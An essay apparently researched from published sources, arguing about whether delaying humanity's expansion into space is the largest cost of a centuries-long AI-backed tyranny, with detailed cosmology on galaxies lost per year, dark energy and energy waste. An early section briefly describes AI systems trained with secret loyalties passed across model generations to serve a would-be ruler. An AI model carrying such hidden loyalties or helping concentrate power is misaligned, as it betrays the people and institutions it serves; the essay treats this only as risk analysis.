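# Delayed cosmic expansion as the main cost of a centuries-long AI-backed tyranny

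## What is the claim that delay would be the main cost of a long tyranny?

An AI-backed tyranny would dominate the world and rely on artificial intelligence for surveillance, force and administration, so that it no longer needed the cooperation of most people. No such regime exists, but researchers have begun to treat it as a serious possibility. They mostly write about how to prevent one, or how bad a permanent one would be. They have written less about how much harm one would do if it eventually ended.

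Suppose an AI-backed tyranny ruled for several centuries, kept humanity from spreading into space, and then fell. Some accounts of the long-term future imply that the delay would be its greatest harm. During the delay, galaxies would have receded out of reach, and stars would have burned with nobody there to use their light. On these accounts, that loss would outweigh everything the regime did to the people who lived under it. This conclusion follows from a short list of premises, each of which a person could accept without being callous, although it sounds perverse and even callous.

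### A regime that can do without its subjects

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, explains that anyone who wanted to seize or keep power illegitimately has needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policy and ordinary citizens to comply. When enough of these people refused, the attempt stalled. AI systems could do their work instead, which would remove this check. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request.

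Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made much the same point in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Coups, invasions and companies such as Amazon all need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, according to 80,000 Hours' 2025 problem profile, *Extreme power concentration*. The need for willing people limits how extreme a project can become, and Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit.

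AI could replace the people a tyrant relies on. Autonomous weapons could put whole armies under one person's control, and automated surveillance, perhaps with reliable lie detection, could do the work of informers. AI systems could also do the work of officials. Hadshar describes a head of state who has government AI systems trained to be loyal to him personally rather than to the law. She also describes the head of an AI company planting secret loyalties in one generation of models, which pass them on to the next, until ministries and armies run on systems loyal to an outsider. Once machines do all the useful economic and military work, subjects have little bargaining power, because nobody needs the labour they would withhold in a strike.

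Such a regime might be murderous or fairly comfortable. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue and people live well on state handouts, but a handful of oligarchs make all the important decisions. The better a regime treats its subjects, the more plausible it is that delay would be a greater loss than the harm done to them.

80,000 Hours' companion profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, finds that no past totalitarian regime kept an unchanging form for more than a century or so. It attributes their fall to outside enemies, internal resistance and succession problems. AI could weaken all three forces, though the profile does not consider lasting totalitarianism likely. The claim about delay assumes that the tyranny would last for centuries.

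A regime with this much control could also keep people on Earth. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines what would become feasible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. According to the paper, an institution that already dominated the world could stay dominant with enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival power, or leaving to settle space outside its control. It might also halt technological progress altogether to avoid new situations that could unsettle its values. The regime could therefore delay expansion into space in at least two ways, by forbidding people to leave or by preventing anyone from building the ships.

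### Lock-in and existential catastrophe

Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-term future, such as who rules or by what values, is very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* describes it in terms of uncertainty, as an event that leaves far fewer outcomes with a real chance of happening.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A tyranny that never ended would qualify even if the human population never shrank. A tyranny that ends after some centuries does not seem to qualify, because later generations can still build nearly everything that people could have built before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* charts disasters by how many people they affect and how severely. Existential risks, which would crush all or almost all future generations,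 occupy one corner of the chart, and "ephemeral global tyranny" falls outside it. A tyranny of five hundred years would affect about twenty generations, which is a great many people but a tiny fraction of all who might ever live.

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, count any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe when it happened if escape looked unlikely, even if people later escaped. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that a definition based on the value actually lost would exclude a dictatorship that turned out to be short-lived.

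The usual terms for cosmic-scale disaster therefore don't clearly cover a temporary tyranny, even though it would be among the worst things ever to happen by any ordinary standard. One argument is that the main loss on that scale would come from delaying cosmic expansion.

### Why waiting could cost anything

A late start on settling space would forfeit some of its resources, because galaxies are moving out of reach and stars are burning through their fuel.

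Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the other 54 galaxies of its Local Group, and it holds other groups and clusters together in the same way. The space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a spacecraft bound for another group has to cross a gap that widens during the trip. If the target is too far away, neither the spacecraft nor a beam of light will ever reach it. A signal sent today could just reach a galaxy at the edge of the reachable region, but a signal sent next year would never get there. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that each year of delay currently puts about three more galaxies out of reach, out of some 20 billion. In about 150 billion years, on the standard cosmological model, nothing beyond the Local Group will be within reach.

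Stars burn up their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gave its name to the value lost while the universe's resources go unused. Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could use those resources to sustain an enormous number of people with good lives. As long as it has not spread out, those people do not exist. Even on his most cautious assumptions, with only biological humans and ten billion of them to an average star, he estimated that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay, in our supercluster of galaxies alone.

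That paper is about the pace of technological progress and does not mention tyranny. But its arithmetic is the same whatever delays expansion into space. Starlight is wasted at the same rate whether drones enforce a ban on expansion or engineering progress is slow. Both produce a delay cost, which is the value lost only because expansion starts later than it otherwise would.

### The argument in four steps

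Applied to a tyranny, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Most of the value that humanity could ever achieve lies in space.
2. The regime postpones expansion into space.
3. The regime ends and leaves no other lasting effect.
4. So, measured against the whole future, the delay is its largest cost.

If the regime has no lasting effect except to delay cosmic expansion, its only costs are what people suffer while it lasts and what the future loses through the delay. The claim is that the delay is the larger cost because it affects billions of galaxies, while the suffering is limited to one planet over some centuries.

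Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life. For the accessible universe, again with biological humans only, he gives a lower bound of 10<sup>34</sup> years, which is ten thousand trillion times as much. Losing even a billionth of the life possible in space would therefore be ten million times as great a loss as losing all the future human life on Earth. If these rough figures are anywhere near right, and if adding up years of life is the right way to measure value, a regime confined to Earth could hardly do enough harm there to match even a slight setback in space.

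Premise 1, that most achievable value lies in space, rests on two large assumptions, one physical and one moral. The physical assumption raises the questions of how much of the reachable universe we lose with each year of delay, and what else is used up or taken in the meantime. The moral one raises the question of which views of value make a delay of centuries matter. Bostrom's argument works best on totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, with no limit and no discount for time. He thinks the argument survives some loosening of those conditions. Many people don't judge outcomes by adding up well-being, and to them the trillions of potential lives lost per second of delay may matter little or not at all.

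Premise 2, that the regime postpones expansion, depends on what the rulers want and when they take power. A tyrant who wanted the galaxies for himself might expand sooner than a free world would have, and 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that whoever leads in AI could be the first to claim resources in space. If nobody could have left for two centuries anyway, two centuries of tyranny might not delay expansion at all. The length of the delay is therefore uncertain, and it could be shorter than the regime's rule.

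Premise 3, that the regime ends and leaves no other lasting effect, may well be the weakest premise. People who live at the start of a tyranny do not know that it will end. They face a permanence risk, the probability that a regime expected to be temporary never ends. The strongest challenge to the claim is that this risk may matter more than the delay. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that even slight changes in the chance of ever reaching the stars matter more than the date of arrival.

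The phrase "measured against the whole future" in step 4's conclusion adds another difficulty. One can state a loss as a quantity, such as a number of galaxies, or as a share of everything that was achievable. The same delay can look enormous as a quantity but tiny as a share.

### The 500-year case

In the example used here, the 500-year case, a regime delays the start of expansion by exactly 500 years, then ends and leaves no other lasting effect. The length is somewhat arbitrary. It is several times longer than any totalitarian regime has lasted, but very short compared with the lifetimes of stars.

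The case specifies how long the delay lasts, but not how long the regime rules. A regime could govern for 700 years and delay expansion by 500 if the first ships would not have been ready for 200 years even without the regime.

It also assumes that humanity survives the regime, that the regime is certain to fall, and that people then set out with the same technology, values and prospects they would have had five centuries earlier, and travel at the same speed. No real tyranny would end so cleanly. Five centuries of indoctrination would surely change the people who emerged from it, and some of the changes could conceivably be good, such as a lasting hatred of concentrated power. The assumptions exclude these effects to isolate the cost of delay. They do not exclude the harm to the people who live and die under the regime. That harm ends with the regime, so it is not a lasting effect in the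 sense of premise 3, but it still counts.

The claim conflates two questions. The first is whether the delay is the regime's largest cost, which depends on the regime's other costs. The second is whether the delay is large, which depends on what it is compared with and would have the same answer if the regime had no other costs.

Whether delay is the largest cost of a tyranny is a separate question from how large that cost is. If a regime fed and housed everyone, tortured nobody and banned space travel for 500 years, delay could easily be its largest cost, mainly because the others would be modest, and still be a tiny share of what humanity can achieve. Delay could also mean that trillions upon trillions of people never live, and still rank second to the chance that the regime would never have fallen.

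Whether the delay would lose a large share of the future, or would only be the largest of a few losses, affects how much risk is worth taking to end the regime early. Suppose a resistance movement could bring the regime down a century early, at a small added risk of a war that kills everyone. In the first case, the chance to reach more galaxies is a reason to accept some of that risk. In the second, it is almost no reason, and the case for acting early has to rest on the people living under the regime.

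## How much of the reachable universe is lost with each year of delay?

Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. His calculation uses little more than school mathematics and a few measured properties of the universe. It also gives the loss for delays of 500 or 500 million years, for slow or fast ships, and for a universe that doesn't expand as the standard model predicts.

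### Why there is a boundary at all

The scale factor, written *a*, is the size of cosmic distances at a given time relative to today, so its present value is 1. It will reach 2 about 11 billion years from now, when the gaps between groups of galaxies will be twice as wide. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. A galaxy that is now 10 billion light years away will be 20 billion light years away by then, but its comoving distance will still be about 10 billion light years, changed only slightly by the galaxy's own motion.

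A ray of light crosses one light year of space every year. On the comoving map it makes less and less headway, because the grid grows while the light travels. It covers 1/*a* light years of the map per year: one today, half of one when the scale factor is 2, and a sixth when it is 6. The farthest that light can ever get, if it leaves at time *t*, is the sum of all those yearly steps:

*r*(*t*) = ∫ *c* d*t*′ / *a*(*t*′), from *t*′ = *t* to *t*′ = ∞

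Here *c* is the speed of light and *r* is the comoving distance that light covers in unlimited time. The sum is finite if the scale factor grows fast enough. On the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, distances eventually double every 12 billion years. Light then covers half as much comoving distance in each 12-billion-year stretch as in the one before, so the sum is finite. If distances were already doubling at that rate, the total would be 17.3 billion light years. The expansion rate today is still somewhat higher than its long-run value, so the true figure is a little lower, and Ord calculates 16.5 billion.

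The affectable universe is the sphere of that radius around the Earth. Nothing anyone does here from now on can affect a galaxy outside it. Its edge is farther away than about 14.4 billion light years, the distance beyond which galaxies recede faster than light, though people sometimes put the edge there. Expanding space carries light along with it, so light can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light.

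Astronomers can see much farther than anyone could travel, because the light they collect set out when everything was closer together. Of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe, fewer than 5% are still within reach. A signal that left at the Big Bang could have covered a comoving distance of 62.9 billion light years. About 98% of the volume once reachable from here was therefore lost before anyone could have launched anything.

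### The loss per year and over 500 years

A light signal that leaves a year late misses the first yearly step in the sum. That step is one light year long because the scale factor is now 1, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one light year per year.

A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so losing a small fraction of the radius means losing three times that fraction of the volume. Each year the radius shrinks by one light year out of 16.5 billion, so the volume shrinks by one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. He assumes an average density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side, which gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. He rounds this up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. About three galaxies therefore drop out of reach each year.

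Three galaxies a year is an average. Galaxies in the same group or cluster go out of reach together, so many years might pass without a loss before a whole cluster is lost. Astronomers may also find far more small, faint galaxies than they have counted so far, which would raise the number lost per year but not the fraction.

A 500-year delay shrinks the radius of the affectable universe by 500 light years, or 3 parts in 100 million. The volume shrinks by 9 parts in 100 million, about the same as three seconds out of a year. That is a loss of about 1,600 galaxies if the affectable universe holds 17.5 billion, or 1,800 if it holds 20 billion. Each century of delay therefore loses about 320 to 360 galaxies.

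The galaxies lost to delay would have been the last that anyone reached. Light leaving today would get to 99% of the galaxies it can ever reach within 100 billion years, but would take about 300 billion years to enter the outermost 500 light years of the reachable region, measured in today's distances. A 500-year delay puts only that outer shell out of reach, and everything nearer can still be reached a little later.

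A 500-year delay would put about the same share of the still-reachable universe out of reach whether it began next year or 50 million years from now. As space expands, the comoving size of the reachable region shrinks, but the comoving distance light travels each year shrinks almost in proportion. The share lost per year therefore stays nearly constant, falling from one part in 5.5 billion today towards one part in 5.8 billion in the distant future.

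### When delay starts to matter

Over longer periods, the losses add up as follows. The shares for periods of one million years or more come from Ord, and each galaxy count is the share multiplied by a total of 20 billion galaxies.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.000009% | about 1,800 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 40 million |
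| 100 million years | 2% | 400 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 4 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 16 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but 55 |

Ord asks whether there is cause to rush, and answers "Not really." Losing 1% of the reachable universe takes 50 million years, as long as 100,000 consecutive 500-year tyrannies. He thinks that even waiting tens of millions of years may not matter much proportionally, but that waiting around a billion years would lose a significant part of the universe. A regime that lasted long enough for the recession of galaxies to cause a serious proportional loss would be effectively permanent.

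As a quantity, the loss still runs to thousands of stars per second, and physics can't settle which measure matters.

### Slower ships and better ships

Ships will travel slower than light, but that makes little difference to the fraction lost, because a ship's total range and the range it loses to delay are both proportional to its speed. A ship that maintains half the speed of light has half of light's ultimate range on the comoving map, or 8.25 billion light years. If it leaves 500 years late, it loses 250 light years of that range, which is again 3 parts in 100 million.

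The absolute loss depends heavily on ship speed, because the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of speed. At half the speed of light, ships could reach an eighth of the affectable universe, and a 500-year delay would put about 200 galaxies out of reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a thousandth of it, or about 20 million galaxies, and the same delay would put one or two out of reach.

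Ord finds that the proportions hold for speeds above about 2% of the speed of light. Slower ships would travel such short distances that the local arrangement of galaxies would matter, and below about 0.2% they might never escape the Milky Way. The calculation also assumes that a ship can maintain its speed. Expanding space slows anything that coasts through it, so a ship would need either continuous thrust or stops along the way where it could accelerate again. A ship that only coasted could lose up to half its range.

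Since range is proportional to speed, slightly faster ships could make up for a late start. Making up for a 500-year delay takes a speed increase of 3 parts in 100 million, or about 4.5 metres per second for a ship at half the speed of light. Ord remarks that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved speeds by even one part in 5 billion. In fact, a third of that improvement would be enough, because volume grows with the cube of speed. The exception is ships already so close to the speed of light that they can barely go any faster.

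Whether the regime lets engineers continue their research matters more than whether it bans launches. If ships are still getting faster by more than one part in 16.5 billion a year, those that leave later can travel farther, so the first launch doesn't determine how far people eventually get. A 500-year ban on launches might put no galaxies out of reach if research stayed on schedule. The full loss occurs when the whole schedule, including research, slips by 500 years, as the 500-year case assumes.

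Ord similarly weighs delay against quality. A year of waiting would make up for the lost galaxies if it improved what people accomplished in each remaining galaxy by one part in 5 billion. For 500 years, the improvement needed is about 9 parts in 100 million. If people came out of the tyranny that much better at building good societies, they would achieve as much in the remaining galaxies as they would have achieved in the slightly larger number reachable without the delay.

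If the five centuries also left people worse at using what they could still reach, by 9 parts in 100 million, the total loss would double. A real regime would almost certainly change its successors by more than that, for better or worse, so treating the loss from delay as the total loss depends heavily on the stipulation that the regime has no other lasting effect.

### Arriving late

A late start also delays arrival at every galaxy that remains reachable, and the delay grows along the way. If two ships travel at the same speed to the same distant galaxy and one leaves 500 years after the other, the later ship still has to cover the comoving distance that the first covered in those 500 years. It does so at the end of the trip, when the scale factor is larger and each year of travel covers less comoving distance. If the scale factor on arrival is 6, covering that distance takes six times as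 long, or 3,000 years.

The scale factor will be about 6 in 30 billion years, so the second ship arrives about 3,000 years after the first at a galaxy the first reaches then. The gap is about 17,000 years at a galaxy the first ship reaches in 60 billion years, and about 170,000 years at one it reaches in 100 billion. Ord estimates that light, or a ship at any constant fraction of its speed, would reach half of the galaxies accessible to it within the first 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The gap grows without limit tothe edge of the first ship's reach, and the second ship never arrives at the roughly 1,600 lost galaxies there.

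Astronomers already see this stretching in light traveling toward us. Events in a galaxy 16.5 billion light years away appear to unfold about three times more slowly than they would nearby, because space has expanded about threefold while their light traveled here.

Three thousand years is only a ten-millionth of a 30-billion-year trip. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion, so anyone who arrived late would still find most of these galaxies shining. The starlight wasted in the meantime is a separate loss.

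### What if dark energy changes?

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space expands. Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If the density is constant, *w* is exactly −1. The Λ (lambda) in ΛCDM stands for this assumption, which has been in some doubt for the past two years.

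The doubt comes mainly from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a typical spacing between galaxies, and cosmologists use it as a ruler to reconstruct how fast space has expanded. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) measured this spacing with 14 million galaxies and combined it with data on the afterglow of the Big Bang and the brightness of supernovae (exploding stars). Dark energy that weakens over time fitted the combined data better than constant dark energy did. The preference was 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three supernova catalogues they used. Chance alone would produce a 3 sigma mismatch about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

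Since then the catalogues' results have moved closer together. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that improved calibration has brought the higher figures down to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. The lowest rose to 3.2 when another team re-estimated the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two of the catalogues into a set of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.1 or 3.3 sigma, depending on the statistical method.

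The preference doesn't seem to depend on any single kind of measurement. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the complete results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, with DESI's and those on the afterglow. They found a preference of 3.0 sigma, and between 2.3 and 3.2 when they left out one type of data at a time. Understated error bars don't explain it either, at least not in any simple way. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) allowed for errors larger than the survey teams had reported, and the preference fell only from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma.

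This evidence falls short of a discovery. Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and they judge the case "Not Proven". They find it a suspicious coincidence that, if *w* is assumed to be constant, the best fit is about −0.97 ± 0.02, so close to −1, when *w* is supposed to vary. The fit with a changing *w* also requires dark energy to have grown denser for part of the past, which the simplest physical models can't produce.

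Cosmologists still disagree about DESI's result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh, who is convinced by it, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted it. Lahav and Shah expect supernovae from the new Rubin Observatory to settle the question within a few years, as long as the best-fit values stay roughly where they are.

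The fraction lost in 500 years depends little on which prediction about cosmic expansion is right. However space expands later, a signal that leaves 500 years late reaches about 500 light years less far, measured in today's distances. The signal's total reach does depend on the expansion, and the share of volume lost is about three times 500 light years divided by that reach. For the loss to be even 1%, the total reach would have to be only 150,000 light years, about one and a half times the width of the Milky Way. Cosmic travel would have to become impossible within a few hundred thousand years, which no serious cosmological model predicts.

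**Endless acceleration.** If *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, Ord expects roughly the same picture as in the standard model. Expansion keeps accelerating, though less steeply, and only a finite number of galaxies is ever reachable. With a constant *w* of −0.8, the reach would be about 24 billion light years, so the 500-year loss would fall from 9 parts in 100 million to about 6. Even so, the number of galaxies lost would roughly double, because more galaxies would lie near the larger boundary.

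If *w* stayed below −1, the universe would end in a Big Rip. Dark energy would grow denser as space expanded and eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and the scale factor would become infinite after a finite time. With a constant *w* of −1.1, about the limit of what Ord considered compatible with the measurements, the end would be more than 110 billion years away and the reach would be about 14 billion light years. A 500-year delay would still lose only one part in 10 million of the reachable universe. Even at −1.5, far outside the measured range, the end would be about 22 billion years away and the delay would lose under two parts in 10 million.

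**Slowing expansion.** Expansion would slow if the best fit to the DESI results continued to hold in the future. On the values that Lahav and Shah plot, matter would again dominate the expansion in about 6 billion years, and the expansion rate would then fall towards zero. Space would still grow forever, but slowly enough that light sent today could eventually reach any galaxy, however distant. It would pass the 16.5-billion-light-year mark in a little over 30 billion years.

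In that universe a 500-year delay would put no galaxy permanently out of reach. It would only make ships arrive later. The scale factor 30 billion years from now would be just under 3 instead of 6, so ships arriving then would be about 1,500 years late rather than 3,000. Ord thinks other things would eventually limit expansion, such as the decay of matter and encounters with other civilisations. But the argument about delay would lose much of its force, which comes from the idea that galaxies become permanently unreachable while a tyrant rules.

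This forecast is uncertain because its formula is a convenient summary of how *w* has changed in the past, not a physical theory, and the trend may not continue. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that expansion isn't accelerating even now. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) describes that as a false alarm, and Lahav and Shah likewise find that detailed analysis of the supernovae doesn't support it.

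*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) proposes a model in which a very light particle accounts for the apparent weakening of dark energy. In the best fit, the constant part of dark energy is negative, so it pulls space together once the particle's effect has faded. Expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when the scale factor is 1.69 times its present value, and the universe collapses in a Big Crunch about 20 billion years from now. With average instead of best-fit parameter values, the universe would last about 7 billion years longer.

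The evidence for the model is weaker than its precise dates suggest. Luu and colleagues started from the 4.2-sigma result, which has since weakened, and they acknowledge that the data also allow a version without a negative cosmological constant. Lahav and Shah examine two simpler ways the universe could recollapse, find that the data favour neither, and conclude that there will be no Big Crunch unless some other physics emerges.

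Even if the model is right, a 500-year delay would shrink the reachable volume by at most about 1.4 parts in 10 million. The scale factor never exceeds 1.69 in the model, so light covers at least 11 billion light years of the map before the crunch. Time would also be scarce, since every galaxy would have to be used before then. Measured in galaxies multiplied by the years people could spend in them, the loss is still only about one part in 10 million.

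## What else is used up or taken while expansion waits?

Galaxies receding out of reach are only one loss from delay. Bostrom opens *Astronomical Waste* with two others, suns "heating empty rooms" and energy "flushed down black holes". A long delay might also let another civilisation take what humanity could have had. About one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe recedes out of reach each year, and the other losses can be compared with that rate.

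### Burning stars

Ord estimates that the stars of the affectable universe together give off 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>54</sup> joules a year. The fraction lost in a year depends on how much light they will ever produce. Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe at about 10<sup>70</sup> joules, counting mass as energy by *E* = *mc*². Dark energy makes up 69% of that. The remaining 3 × 10<sup>69</sup> joules are almost all matter, and less than 0.001% of it will ever leave the stars as light. That makes at most 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> joules of starlight, so a year's delay wastes about one part in 24 billion of it.

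A separate inventory gives a similar answer. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, count 1.9 × 10<sup>50</sup> kilograms of stars within about 13 billion light years and calculate that a typical star radiates 0.068% of its mass over its lifetime. Scaled up to the full 16.5 billion light years, their figures imply 2.2 × 10<sup>64</sup> joules of starlight and a yearly loss of one part in 17 billion. The number of stars is very uncertain (Ord gives a range of 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup>), so a fair range for the yearly loss is one part in 10 to 30 billion. Over 500 years that comes to 2 to 5 parts in 100 million, somewhat less than the 9 parts in 100 million lost to recession.

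At the present rate, stars would use up all their fuel in about 20 billion years. The rate will fall, however, because much of today's light comes from large, bright stars that run out of fuel quickly. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

These estimates simplify by assuming that every galaxy loses exactly one year of today's light for each year of delay. The gap between an early and a late arrival actually grows with distance, while the stars grow dimmer. It is easier to compare how much light the two civilisations collect at a given date. A civilisation that left 500 years late is always 500 light years behind in comoving distance. After 30 billion years, when light-speed ships would have covered about 13 billion light years, it has 11 parts in 100 million fewer galaxies to collect light from. The shortfall then falls towards 9 parts in 100 million. It is proportionally larger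 in the early years, but both civilisations hold few galaxies then. Late arrivals and lost galaxies together therefore reduce the total starlight that anyone could have collected by about one part in 10 million.

All this is about starlight alone. A burned-out star still holds more than 99.9% of its original energy as mass, either in its remains or in gas it has shed. Black holes offer one way to extract it. Matter spiralling towards a black hole forms an accretion disc, which gets hot enough to glow. According to Ord, this process turns 5.7% of the matter's mass into light, about 84 times the share that a star converts in its whole life.

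The more of this energy a civilisation can use, the less the wasted starlight matters. The table starts from the estimate of one part in 17 billion and uses Sandberg and colleagues' figures for the amounts of matter. In their inventory, ordinary matter, most of it thin gas between the galaxies, has about 18 times the mass of the stars.

| What a civilisation can use | Energy compared with starlight alone | Share lost per year | Share lost in 500 years |
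|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight only | 1 | 1 in 17 billion | 3 in 100 million |
| All stars, fed to black holes | 84 times | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 4 in 10 billion |
| All ordinary matter, fed to black holes | 1,500 times | 1 in 26 trillion | 2 in 100 billion |
| All ordinary matter, converted completely | 27,000 times | 1 in 460 trillion | 1 in a trillion |

The last two rows are optimistic. Ord warns that the gas between galaxies may be too thin to use, and the table leaves out dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. Even if a civilisation fed only the stars to black holes, the wasted starlight would be about 260 times smaller than the loss from recession. Ord calls the lost starlight "insignificant" if a civilisation can harness any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter.

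The energy lost to black holes is also small. About 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars ends up there, according to Sandberg and colleagues. In a galaxy with 100 billion stars that turns one solar mass of gas into stars each year, black holes would take in about one part in 2 trillion of the stars' total mass per year. Some of that energy may be recoverable. Galaxies also lose gas in winds, and stars and gas in collisions. The amounts are uncertain, but gravity seems to hold back nearly all of the wind from a large galaxy. Galaxies will eventually eject most of their stars, but only over about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

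### Saving energy for a colder universe

There is also an argument that a civilisation should leave most of its energy unspent for hundreds of billions of years. It starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Halving *T* halves the energy needed to erase a bit. A computer can avoid this energy use for most of its work if every step is reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and free up memory.

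Empty space will be the coldest natural place to dump heat. The afterglow of the Big Bang currently keeps it at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but this temperature falls as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees, set by a faint radiation that comes with accelerating expansion. One joule would then be enough for about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as it is today. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the Earth's mass, turned into energy, would then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

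"That is not dead which can eternal lie" suggests that advanced civilisations might expand, secure their matter and then aestivate, or lie dormant until the universe is colder. Its main aim is to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It also acknowledges that the full gain from waiting may be out of reach. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> degrees above absolute zero, errors would come mainly from quantum effects that cooling does not reduce. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the gain by then would be a factor of some 300 million. Computers also produce heat, so even a civilisation the size of a supercluster that used just one watt in total would stay well above the lowest temperature that space will reach.

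If this argument is right, a regime that stopped everyone from using the stars for 500 years would hardly harm a civilisation whose goal was to compute as much as possible, because it would have left nearly all its energy unused during those centuries anyway. The stars would still lose mass as light, but Sandberg and colleagues consider that loss, 0.068%, too small to be worth preventing.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion. They object that the heat doesn't have to go into empty space. If a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one, an engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasing, and the cold body can absorb the entropy (roughly, the disorder) removed from the computer's memory. The number of bits this can erase depends on how far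 the two bodies are from a common temperature, not on the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, so a civilisation can use them at any time without giving up a bonus for waiting.

In their analysis, waiting is worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. Until then, it can also build an enormous container, trap some of the background radiation and use the contrast between that radiation and its other stores. The cooling of space is therefore another reason to take control of more matter, even inert matter.

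The reply seems the stronger argument because it identifies an assumption that the case for waiting needs but does not defend. Sandberg also confirmed that it summarises his argument fairly. But the reply tests the idea in a simplified model, and cautions that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might undermine both sides' conclusions.

The dispute affects how much the wasted starlight matters. Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation loses future computation if it lets entropy escape into a sky that is still too warm. Unmanaged stars constantly release entropy this way, so wasted starlight is still a loss, though a small one if people can also use the rest of the matter.

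Expanding late is still harmful on both accounts. A colder universe doesn't make lost galaxies reachable again, and Sandberg and colleagues' sleepers have to expand before they sleep. A civilisation might try to bring distant matter home before the expansion of space put it out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that only 7.7% of the reachable mass would make it back, even if colonists travelled at the speed of light and could use any kind of matter as fuel. That would still be about 2,700 times the original mass of the home supercluster, so patient civilisations have good reason to start collecting early.

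### Rival civilisations

Another civilisation might reach some of the galaxies first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which appear at random places, expand in all directions at the same constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and keep expanding until they meet another grabby civilisation.

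The model has three adjustable numbers. The first is the expansion speed, which they infer from the empty sky. Astronomers would see huge patches in the sky if civilisations expanded slowly, and they see none. With fast expansion, a civilisation close enough for us to see would probably have reached us already. They therefore conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. The second number is how often such civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. The third is a power, *n*, which reflects how many very unlikely steps lie between dead matter and advanced life. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* grows as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>, and the history of life on Earth suggests a middle value of about 6 for *n*.

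Hanson and colleagues built the model to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long. Advanced life also requires several unlikely steps, so most of it should arise in the distant future. But if grabby civilisations fill the universe before then, advanced life has a deadline, and anyone who finds an empty sky must have appeared before it.

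With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They would then end up with at most about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies they could reach if cosmology were the only limit.

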